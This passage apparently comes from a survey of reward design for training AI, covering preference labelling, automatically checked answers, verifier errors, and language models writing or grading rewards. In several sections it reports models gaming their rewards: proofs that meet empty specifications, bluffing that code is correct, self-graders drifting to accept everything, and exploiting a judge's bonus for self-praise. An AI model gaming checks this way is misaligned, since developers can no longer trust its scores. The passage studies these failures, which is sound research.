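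This result depends on labellers making mistakes. A perfect labeller would always prefer a quick delivery to a slow one, and a slow one to a broken parcel. Those choices give the order of the outcomes but not the size of the differences, so they can't show whether a 10% risk of breaking the parcel is worth the extra speed. If labellers make more mistakes when two clips are closer in value, their error rate shows how far apart the clips are.

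But people also make mistakes for other reasons. Someone who answers at random 10% of the time will pick the better clip at most 95% of the time, however much better it is. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, that 95% corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.9, even if one clip showed a delivery and the other a serious injury. Christiano and colleagues assumed this 10% rate of random answers in their model of the labeller.

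### One reward for people who disagree

When many people supply the comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model treats their disagreements as noise around one shared set of scores. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

Suppose 55% of people rank three answers, from best to worst, as A, B, C, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of people who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

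| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 110 |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 145 |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 45 |

The fitted reward ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B. If all three pairs come up equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. The reward model therefore predicts that 63% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

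B is a reasonable compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45% of people rank A last. However, B wins only because the developer included C in the comparisons. Without C, A would win by 55 to 45. The choice of which answers to compare can therefore change which answer gets the highest reward.

Labellers can also gain by lying. If everyone in the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's total would fall to 90 and C's would rise to 100, leaving A first with 110. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this incentive is a known weakness of the Borda count.

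Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. In another of their examples, a chatbot advises school students about college, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers that omit it. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20 points. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points on average, yet four out of five comparisons go against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always use comparisons alone to rank answers by their average benefit. They also warn that giving more weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous.

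Their own method, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people disagree or that labellers judged by different standards. They tested it on a data set in which half the comparisons were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, without telling the reward model which was which. They then gave reward models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. A standard reward model preferred the harmful answer in 25% of pairs. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range cut this to 13% and lowered accuracy on helpfulness only from 68% to 66%.

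The improvement came from cautious scoring, because the same version did worse (32%) than the standard model when it used the average score. The researchers tested only the reward models' preferences and did not train a chatbot on them. The method can find answers that people disagree about, but the developer still has to decide whose view should count.

### Work that only experts can judge

People can judge a clip of a robot walking in a few seconds, but a legal brief takes longer. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI test of AI on real professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to compare finished pieces of work that take a professional seven hours on average to produce. Each comparison took over an hour, roughly 900 times as long as one in the 2017 experiments. Even so, the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance.

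*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same rate of agreement for long research reports. At least three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of reports, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law and science than on art and daily life. The researchers deliberately kept pairs whose reports were similar in quality, so experts would presumably agree more often on an ordinary mix.

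Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical ceiling on how accurately a model trained on these labels can predict them. That ceiling is probably too low, because each pair's final label was a majority vote. If experts in general split 83 to 17 on every pair, two of them would agree 72% of the time and three would be unanimous 58% of the time, both close to what Lv and colleagues found. But a model that always sided with the larger group would match the majority vote of three experts 92% of the time. The best model in the paper reached 65.7%, so it may have more room to improve than the researchers suggest.

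Careful procedures can raise agreement, but they take more time. For *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), another test based on research reports, annotators agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussing their answers. Discussion may correct mistakes, but it may also lead people to defer to whoever argues best. For *OSReward* (2026), three people independently judged each recording of an AI agent using a computer and wrote down their reasons. Disagreements went to more experienced reviewers. The whole process took about 800 hours.

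Expert time is also expensive. Mercor pays around 30,000 professionals, including lawyers and doctors, by the hour to train AI models, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Hornstein and Weinberg, in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*, report that Mercor's competitor Handshake now earns nearly $1 billion a year from such work, up from $550 million. At an assumed $100 an hour, 5,500 hour-long comparisons would cost $550,000, compared with $36 for an Atari game in 2017. Developers are willing to pay such sums, but each comparison costs more as the work gets longer and harder.

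Paying for more human judgements doesn't help with things that people don't notice. The usual rewards for the simulated robots penalised large torques (twisting forces at the joints), but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because nobody watching a video can see torque. Similarly, a care robot that presses too hard on a patient's arm may look gentle on video. Experts can also all miss the same error, so their agreement doesn't show that they are right. If they miss an error in a polished report, the reward model learns to give similar reports high scores, and training makes the policy write more of them.

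### What is left for the designer

Human feedback removes the need to turn a goal into a formula. Nobody had to define a backflip in terms of joint angles or decide how many points a good landing was worth. Writing such a formula is a large part of specifying a reward, and most of the people who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty failed at it.

But the designer still has to decide what to ask and when. Christiano and colleagues told labellers to prefer clips in which a simulated four-legged robot was "standing upright". The robot learned better from their answers than from artificial ones computed from the task's true reward, so the instruction worked as handwritten reward shaping. When all the comparisons came from early in training, a policy playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the ball in play indefinitely. Labellers therefore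 had to keep judging new behaviour as the policy changed.

Raters can agree far more often when the questions are narrower. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI on professional tasks, human raters judged whether each piece of work met specific pass-or-fail criteria, and they agreed 99.8% of the time. GDPval used different tasks, so the gap between 99.8% and 71% doesn't fairly measure the effect of the criteria. Someone still has to write the criteria and decide how much each one counts, which is reward design written in words. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's contractors help create the tasks and marking guides for its tests in medicine, law, consulting and banking.

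If the delivery company moves into the hospital, it could keep its reward model from the campus and collect comparisons only for what is new. It would have to find clips of crowded corridors and choose whether nurses, patients or managers should judge them. It would also need to know which mistakes the judges tend to make, such as trusting a robot because it moves smoothly. The company couldn't settle any of this from the comparisons, and a wrong choice would be harder to spot in a trained network than in a few lines of handwritten reward.

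## Do automatically checked answers solve the problem?

For some tasks, nobody has to judge the output. A program can compare an answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such a program, the verifier, as its source of reward. The method became popular after DeepSeek used it to train R1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe it as a loop:

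1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, often eight.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns the comparison into a number called the advantage:

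$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers pass, each passing answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing answer has one of −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model therefore has to solve a problem occasionally before RLVR can teach it to solve the problem reliably.

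Mathematics and code suit the method because checking is fast and gives the same result every time. For example, answers in the American competition AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the verifier only has to compare two numbers. Tan (2026) estimates in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that a single training run called its verifier about 200,000 times. If each call had been an hour-long expert comparison, like those for GDPval, the checking would have taken one expert about a century of working time.

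### A verifier is a specification too

Somebody still has to decide in advance what the verifier will accept, and a mistake in that decision can make it accept wrong answers or reject right ones. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) give the example of a verifier that compares answers character by character, which would reject $\frac{1}{e^2} - \frac{1}{6}$ if the answer key has $\frac{6 - e^2}{6e^2}$, even though the two are equal.

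A verifier may also pass a wrong answer. Suppose a model must write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the largest number comes last in all three test lists. A function that returns the last number passes every test. MBPP, a widely used set of basic Python problems, has about three tests per problem. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, cites an audit of two other public sets of coding tasks, where the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

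Formal verification removes the problem of untested inputs. The programmer writes a specification, and a proof checker confirms that the program meets it for every possible input. In Dafny, a programming language designed for this, a postcondition states what must be true of the result. If a program is supposed to find the largest number in a list, an obvious postcondition is that the result is at least as large as every number in the list. But as *SpecRL* points out, a program could meet this postcondition by returning 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. The specification also has to require that the result is in the list.

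### Correct proofs of the wrong thing

Tan trained a language model to write Dafny programs, with the proof checker as the main source of reward. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Tan then read the model's answers to five of these tasks and found two kinds of shortcut.

In a task about packing cowbells, the postcondition required only that the result not be negative, and the model's program returned 0. In a task about the area of a farm, the specification included a helper function that computed the answer, $ab - a - b + 1$, and the model's program called that function.

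The proof checker made no mistake in either case, because both programs met their specifications. The cowbell program is useless for packing cowbells. The farm program gives the right answer, but the model earned full reward without working out the area, so it learned to look for the answer in the question.

Five tasks are too few to show how much of the rise came from shortcuts. To remove weak tasks, Tan had a language model rate each one for difficulty, for how well the specification matched the description, and for how much of the answer it revealed. Tan kept only 1,149 of the 2,334 tasks. On these, the average held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and fell to 9.7% by the end of training. The new set also drew on more sources and used a different answer format, so the drop doesn't measure the earlier cheating.

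*SpecRL* reverses the task by having the model write the specification for an existing program. A candidate specification earns 0.2 if it compiles and 0.5 if the proof checker also accepts it. Specifications that guarantee nothing earn zero, such as those with a postcondition that just reads "true" or a precondition that no input can meet. Candidates also earn zero if they contain "assume" statements, which make the checker accept a claim without proof.

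The rest of the reward, up to another 0.5, comes from negative tests. A program runs the code on sample inputs, and a language model changes the outputs to wrong ones. The reward rises with the number of these wrong outputs that the specification rejects. When the researchers removed the negative tests from training, specifications rejected 14% fewer wrong outputs. When they removed the proof requirement instead, the model learned to write strict specifications that it could not prove. Its specifications rejected 32% more wrong outputs, but the checker could verify fewer of them than before reinforcement learning began.

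These safeguards only test whether a specification matches the program, so if the program does something nobody wanted because of a bug, the highest-scoring specification will describe the buggy behavior.

### The arithmetic of false passes

Even a low error rate can spoil the reward on a hard task. Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and also a share $f$ of wrong ones. If a share $c$ of the model's attempts are right, the share of passes that are wrong is

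$$\frac{f(1-c)}{c + f(1-c)}$$

With $f$ at 2%, this gives:

| Attempts that are right | Passes that are wrong |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66% |
| 5% | 28% |
| 20% | 7% |
| 50% | 2% |

The same verifier is almost harmless when the model solves a task half the time, but misleading when the model rarely solves it. GRPO's small groups add to the problem. When 5% of attempts are right, about 23% of the groups of eight with at least one pass have only false passes, so training on those groups reinforces only wrong answers.

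Rad and colleagues expect tests to become less reliable as coding problems get harder. If 10% of wrong attempts passed on the task that the model solves 5% of the time, two thirds of the rewarded attempts would be wrong. Rewards are therefore least reliable on hard tasks, where developers most want further progress.

### Random errors and repeated ones

The effect of false passes also depends on whether the verifier makes the same mistake every time. An example is the task where 5% of attempts are right and the false-pass rate is 2%.

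If the errors are random, any wrong answer passes one time in fifty, while a right answer always passes. A right answer therefore gets an average reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.02, so training keeps favouring right answers. Rad and colleagues show in a simplified model of GRPO that wrong answers die out whenever right answers pass more often than wrong ones. Random errors then affect only how long this takes.

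Now suppose that the 2% consists of one wrong answer that passes every time. It earns a reward of 1, the same as a right answer. In the simplest theory, training makes passing answers more common but keeps their proportions relative to one another the same. The model ends up passing every time but giving the wrong answer 28% of the time.

Experiments with random errors fit the optimistic theory. Plesner and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on MBPP. With a fixed probability $p$, they reversed every test result for a whole group of answers, drawing afresh each time the model met a problem. Reversing the results also reverses the advantages, so the average advantage is

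$$(1-p)A + p(-A) = (1-2p)A$$

With 20% noise in the verifier, the training signal is 60% as strong as with a correct one and still points in the right direction, but it disappears at 50% noise. With a correct verifier, the model scored 0.890 on held-out problems. Its score stayed within one percentage point of that with up to 20% noise and fell by about two points at 30%. These are estimates from a few runs, and the 95% interval for the change at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

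Plesner and colleagues say that these experiments do not cover a verifier's persistent blind spots. In another experiment, they replaced the tests with a language model that predicted whether the code would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 0.704, and the true score later fell even as the judge's rewards rose. They did one run with each judge, but these more realistic errors did much more damage than random noise at 20%.

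Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built particular errors into a verifier for decimal arithmetic. With a correct verifier, their models improved from about 20% right to 90%. The errors had very different effects:

| Error built into the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes at a moderate rate | Slower learning, similar final level |
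| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final level |
| Passes any answer close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Wrongly rejecting answers did little lasting harm because the models could learn to avoid whatever caused the rejections. For example, one model switched to Chinese when the verifier rejected all answers in English. The word "python" was so harmful because it came with a habit of writing code that the model could not run and inventing the output. "Certainly", by contrast, usually came before ordinary, mostly correct working.

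A verifier's initial error rate did not predict how much it harmed training. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer initially passed fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results.

### Do real test suites do this much damage?

Zhang trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 MBPP problems. The reward for one version came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the reward for the other came from MBPP+, which has about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same, and each version had five training runs of 400 steps.

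The original tests passed many incorrect programs. Zhang found that 48% of the 2,821 attempts that passed them but failed MBPP+ were definitely wrong. The others included correct programs that MBPP+, the stronger verifier, wrongly rejected. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false.

Even so, the stronger tests improved the held-out score by only 0.20 percentage points, and a gap above 0.75 points is unlikely given the data. The held-out score came from MBPP+-style tests, which should if anything have favoured the model trained on them. The share of false passes stayed about the same throughout training, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. The weak tests overstated progress by about 8 points of reward but apparently taught the model few new errors. Zhang limits this conclusion to small models and short training runs.

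This is much milder than the collapse that Egashira and colleagues saw. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest that the difference depends on how many problems the verifier accepts the same wrong answer for. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one specific wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's overall error rate fixed.

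Suppose the verifier accepts 13 as an answer to 7 × 8. The network uses the same weights for every problem, so rewarding 13 there also makes the network more likely to answer 13 on other problems. Training on the other 63 problems counteracts this if the verifier rejects 13 on them, but not if it accepts 13 on every problem.

Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the answers that passed the check were wrong. After training, this share fell to 2.5% when the checker accepted each wrong answer on only one problem. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16%, ranging from 2% to 56% across runs. With larger training steps, wrong answers that were accepted on many problems spread in every run, reaching more than 70% of passing answers on average. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong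 answer no longer affected the results.

Counting a verifier's errors can be a poor way to decide which ones to fix. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of errors. Accuracy was higher when the repair removed a wrong answer that the verifier accepted everywhere than when it removed scattered errors. The difference was 8 percentage points with small training steps and 38 with larger ones.

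They suggest that Zhang's false passes did not spread because each was specific to one problem, whereas a trick such as editing the test file would work on many. The idea is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a full-sized language model. It also doesn't fully match Zhang's results, because the false passes held steady and, under the theory, scattered errors should decline.

### What the training record cannot show

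Suppose the share of attempts that pass the automatic check rises from 50% to 60%, but the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 30%. Correct answers fall from 45% to 42% of attempts, while the developer sees only that the reward has gone up.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that more careful monitoring of the same data can't solve this. Two worlds could have the same verifier, with every answer it passes being right in one world and some being wrong in the other. The model would receive identical rewards in both, so no method that uses only the training records could tell them apart. No such method can guarantee to make wrong answers rarer without also making right ones rarer.

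The result assumes that the developer has no other information about which answers are right. In practice there are ways to get some:

- Before training, Zhang drew 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and ran them through both sets of tests. The problems with the most false passes in this check were mostly those with the most during training (a correlation of 0.80).
- Moya and colleagues audited some of the accepted answers and used the results to correct training. In a language-model experiment, this reversed a fall in correctness.
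- Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect verifier for one training step in ten. This mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but preventing a collapse took a switch every other step.

All these methods need a better check than the original verifier, at least for a sample of answers. A longer list of tests can provide this for basic Python problems, but a better check may be hard to find for a problem nobody has solved.

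### Rewarding guesses

Training with a perfect verifier can still reinforce bad habits if the verifier checks only the final answer. A correct answer reached by invalid reasoning gets the same reward as one reached by sound reasoning. This scoring also favors guessing over admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) credits Kalai and colleagues with making this point about language models in 2025.

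The obvious remedy is a penalty $\lambda$ for wrong answers. If the chance of being right is $p$, an answer then earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

and is worth giving only if $p$ is above $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. A penalty of 1 makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. The designer now has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than none, much as the designers of driving rewards had to put a number on a crash.

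Too large a penalty can make a model stop answering almost every problem. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small model that got about 70% of its answers to school maths problems right. It kept answering with a penalty of about 3, but with a penalty of about 9 it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems, although it could have solved many more.

Some claims are harder to check than others, which creates a different incentive. Suppose a model must say whether a program has a bug. If it answers "buggy", it can give an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm this. No set of tests can confirm "correct", so a reward based on tests rewards that answer whenever they find no failure, even if the program has a bug they missed.

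Let the bluff pay $b$ and a working counterexample pay $r$, and let $p$ be the chance that the model's counterexample works. Looking for the bug is the better policy on average when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the models in the study found a working counterexample in 73.5% of its attempts. Equal rewards for a counterexample and a bluff would therefore favour bluffing, and the reward for a counterexample would have to be at least 1.36 times as large to change that. Across seven sets of conditions, no run with the ratio above 1 ended with the model almost always bluffing or, where the easy option was "I don't know", almost always giving that answer.

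Below 1, training at first makes bluffs more common, but it can also improve the model's counterexamples. If they improve quickly enough, honesty recovers. The race in the paper's title is between these two effects. To test this, the researchers compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, five models trained with the checker ended up mostly honest, and none trained with the lottery did.

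The bluffing models still represented the difference between true and false claims. In the collapsed runs on one set of logic puzzles, a simple classifier could separate the two using the network's internal activity.

Rewarding models much more for catching bugs causes the opposite error. When Bottman and Oblomkov raised the ratio to 3, their two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, both did about as well as before training.

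## Can language models write or supply the reward?

The delivery company could describe good behaviour in a hospital corridor in a few sentences and have a language model turn the description into a reward. The model could write the reward function as code, which would then run during training without the model. Or it could read an account of each attempt and return a score.

### Writing reward code

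Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error that human designers go through. Their system gives GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a short description of a task and the simulator's source code with any existing reward removed. It then repeats a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. The system trains a policy on each candidate that runs without errors.
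3. A fitness function that comes with the task scores each policy, for example by whether a robot hand completed a handover.
4. The system writes a summary of how the fitness score and each term of the best reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 reads the summary and writes 16 revised versions.

The summary helps GPT-4 identify which term to change. When GPT-4 received only the fitness score, average performance on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

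The search takes up to 400 training runs per task, with five rounds and five restarts. On 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks, its rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who designed the tasks. Many of these rewards had little in common with the human ones. The search also improved on human rewards when it started from them. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less skilled at combining them into a reward.

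Later methods have mostly changed how the search for rewards works. *R²E* (2026) divides the work among specialised roles and keeps a permanent pool of the best rewards. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robot navigation, has three stages and uses training results only in the last two. Many such refinements may add little. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 design choices, and only four clearly helped, including summarising the feedback and showing the model its last four rounds. Extra rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because later revisions mostly adjusted weights.

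### Does the search repeat human mistakes?

Human designers in the Hungry Thirsty study overfitted their rewards to one algorithm. Eureka's search can also overfit, because it keeps whichever reward works best in its own training runs. Ma and colleagues tested the final rewards with a single algorithm, so their results do not show whether the rewards would work with another. Overfitting is less of a problem when a program writes the reward, because a team that changes its algorithm can rerun the search, which uses computing instead of expert time.

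The participants' other common failure was to write a reward that did not encode the task. In an automated search, this risk moves to the fitness function. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) notes that automated methods still need human-designed metrics. A fitness function is often easier to write than a reward, because it only has to recognise success, not guide an untrained policy towards it. But if it has a flaw, 400 training runs will search thoroughly for policies that exploit it.

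A model can also replace the fitness function. One method, RDA, gives a vision-language model frames from a video of the trained policy and prompts it to rate how fully the robot completed the task. In the *Bird's-Eye View* comparison, an improved version of RDA ranked second overall without using the benchmark's score. The top-ranked method was a variant of RDA that did use the score.

However, video leaves out a lot. When two of the researchers rated task completion from video, their ratings correlated with the benchmark's score at 0.78 for a robot arm, but only 0.36 for the care robot and 0.26 for the humanoid. Some of this gap comes from flaws in the benchmark's humanoid rewards, but contact force and exact speed are also hard to see. The researchers also found that their model judge had scored clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome.

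Ma and colleagues also had a person write the feedback in step 4. A simulated humanoid trained this way ran slightly slower than one trained with the fully automatic version, but a large majority of 20 people preferred its gait.

### Asking a model for the score

In the second use, the model's answer is the reward. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a description of a task, a user's wishes, and an account of what the learner had done, then asked whether the learner's behavior matched the wishes. They converted a "yes" to a reward of 1 and a "no" to a reward of 0.

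One task was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. A user might want an agent that rejects any offer below 30%. With ten labelled examples, GPT-3 judged offers about as well as an ordinary classifier trained on the same examples. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate but the classifier did not. Removing the explanation lowered GPT-3's accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average.

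The user therefore had much less to write, but the researchers still had to write programs that turned each game into text and each reply into a number. For another set of games, they also adjusted the prompt's wording on one game before using it on the rest.

### Grading against a rubric

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging an answer, and it leaves the judge less to decide. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write a separate rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and science questions, using a reference answer as a guide. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, then checked the trained model's answers. If $c_j$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

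$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The weights were 1 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. For a question about a child's fever, saying when to see a doctor might be essential, asking the child's age important, explaining how to take a temperature optional, and recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children, a pitfall. An answer that only forgets to ask the age earns $2.2/2.9$, or 0.76. One that only makes the aspirin mistake earns 0.69, slightly less.

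In another version, the judge reads the rubric but gives one overall score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. The researchers compared several sources for its rubrics, and judges without rubrics, on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians:

| What the judge had during training | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
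| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A physician's rubric | 34.8% |
| A model's rubric, written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Models could therefore replace physicians as authors of the rubric, but they did so best with a trustworthy answer to work from.

One weakness of the study is that GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the main HealthBench results, so a model that had learned what this judge scores highly would also have done well on the test. The study's other test used multiple-choice science questions, which don't have this problem. Rubrics improved scores there by up to 7% over a judge without them, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

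Rubrics can also supplement a verifier. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise invalid steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

### Letting a model grade itself

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, studied model judges on a task where they could measure the judges' mistakes. They trained a model to follow instructions such as "use exactly three bullet points", which a program can check. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist, a language model judged each item, and the reward was the share of the $K$ items that it accepted:

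$$R_{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k$$

Here $\rho_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts item $k$ and 0 otherwise. An answer that meets two of three requirements earns two thirds.

Partial credit reduces the effect of the judge's errors. A judge with 20 billion parameters recognised only 48% of fully correct answers when it assessed each answer as a whole, but 87% of satisfied requirements when it checked them one at a time. If errors are independent, an answer that meets all five of its requirements has about a 50% chance of passing all five checks. With partial credit, however, one mistaken rejection removes a fifth of the reward instead of all of it. The drawback is that incomplete answers also earn some reward.

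With this judge, training raised the model's score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 73.9% to 84.2%. Training with a 120-billion-parameter judge raised it to 85.0%, and training with the rule-based program raised it to 88.9%. Better checklists and better judges both helped. In shorter runs with the smaller judge, using checklists written by DeepSeek-R1 instead of by the untrained model added 7.3 points. With DeepSeek-R1's checklists, using the smaller judge instead of the untrained model as the judge added 8.6 points, and using the larger judge added another 1.6.

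Dash and colleagues next used the same network to write answers and grade them. Such a network can earn more reward by writing better answers or by grading more leniently, and training reinforces both. The grading drifted towards accepting everything, and the IFEval score fell to 55.1% after 400 steps.

To prevent this, the researchers also trained the network on judgements whose correct verdicts were known and on its own most confident verdicts. They added a penalty for accepting items in answers that had failed overall. The best version reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a small gain that still depended on correct verdicts supplied from outside.

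Conditional Expectation Reward uses the trained model in a different way. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, wanted to reward right answers that are worded differently from the reference. Their method never asks the model for a verdict. Instead, it measures whether the reasoning that leads to an answer $a$ also tends to lead to the reference answer $a^*$. The model writes several solutions $s_1, \dots, s_M$ to a question $q$, and the reward is

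$$\rho(a, a^*) \approx \frac{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j, q)\,\pi(a^* \mid s_j, q)}{\sum_j \pi(a \mid s_j, q)}$$

This is the average probability of the reference answer, with most weight on the solutions that make $a$ likely.

Take the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the reference answer "No", and some invented probabilities for two solutions:

| | "No" | "It is not deterministic" | "Yes" |
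|---|---|---|---|
| Sound solution | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Confused solution | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The reworded correct answer receives a reward of $(0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.2)/0.4 = 0.5$, while "Yes" receives 0.2. An exact-match verifier would give both zero.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the average of the exact reward equals the probability that the model gives the reference answer word for word. The model therefore cannot raise its average by grading more leniently, as a model that judges its own answers can. Near misses still earn some reward, however. On a counting problem whose answer was 14, the answer 13 earned 0.313 and the answer 94 earned almost nothing.

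The gains were small. After training on 50,000 non-mathematical questions with this method, a 4-billion-parameter model averaged 48.7% on six tests, compared with 47.6% using hand-written matching rules and 47.7% using a separate model as verifier. When trained on maths, the model did about as well with this method as with the rules. The method also needs a reference answer for every question, so it can't be used for tasks such as writing a story.

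### Does training on one kind of reward help with other tasks?

If each kind of task needs its own judge, language models only partly relieve the labour problem that worried Mathewson. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested how far training carries over in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026). They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the prompts and whether the reward came from a verifier or from a reward model that had learned from preference data and never saw a reference answer.

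| Prompts | Reward | Maths | Code | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The columns show percentages on MATH500, HumanEval and AlpacaEval 2. Training on chat with a reward model improved maths and code almost as much as training on maths with a verifier. Training with a verifier improved conversation much less. Both the prompts and the reward affected conversation, since the reward model added only 4.4 points when training used maths prompts but 12.7 when it used the broader questions.

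The conversation scores come from a model judge, which might share the reward model's biases. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores (21.9 for chat training and 8.9 for maths training) but ranked them in the same order.

One learned reward can serve several kinds of task, at least for small models. But training on just 1,000 chat prompts produced most of the gain in maths, which suggests that it mainly brought out abilities the model already had. On harder competition problems, training with the verifier still did slightly better than training with the learned reward (14.3% to 11.7%). These short runs can't show whether a reward model could guide the much longer training that produces the strongest reasoning models.

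### When training exploits the judge

Judges often favour long answers, flattery or particular phrases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately built such preferences into a judge to see when a model would learn to exploit them during training. The judge added a bonus of 0.5 for one feature, such as certain words or self-praise. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It generally did so sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers.

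The bonus for self-praise did the most damage. Training on medical questions without any bonus raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8% to 47.4%, but with this bonus the score fell to 36.1%. In the two settings without exploitation, the researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was rare and that the model might have found it with longer training.

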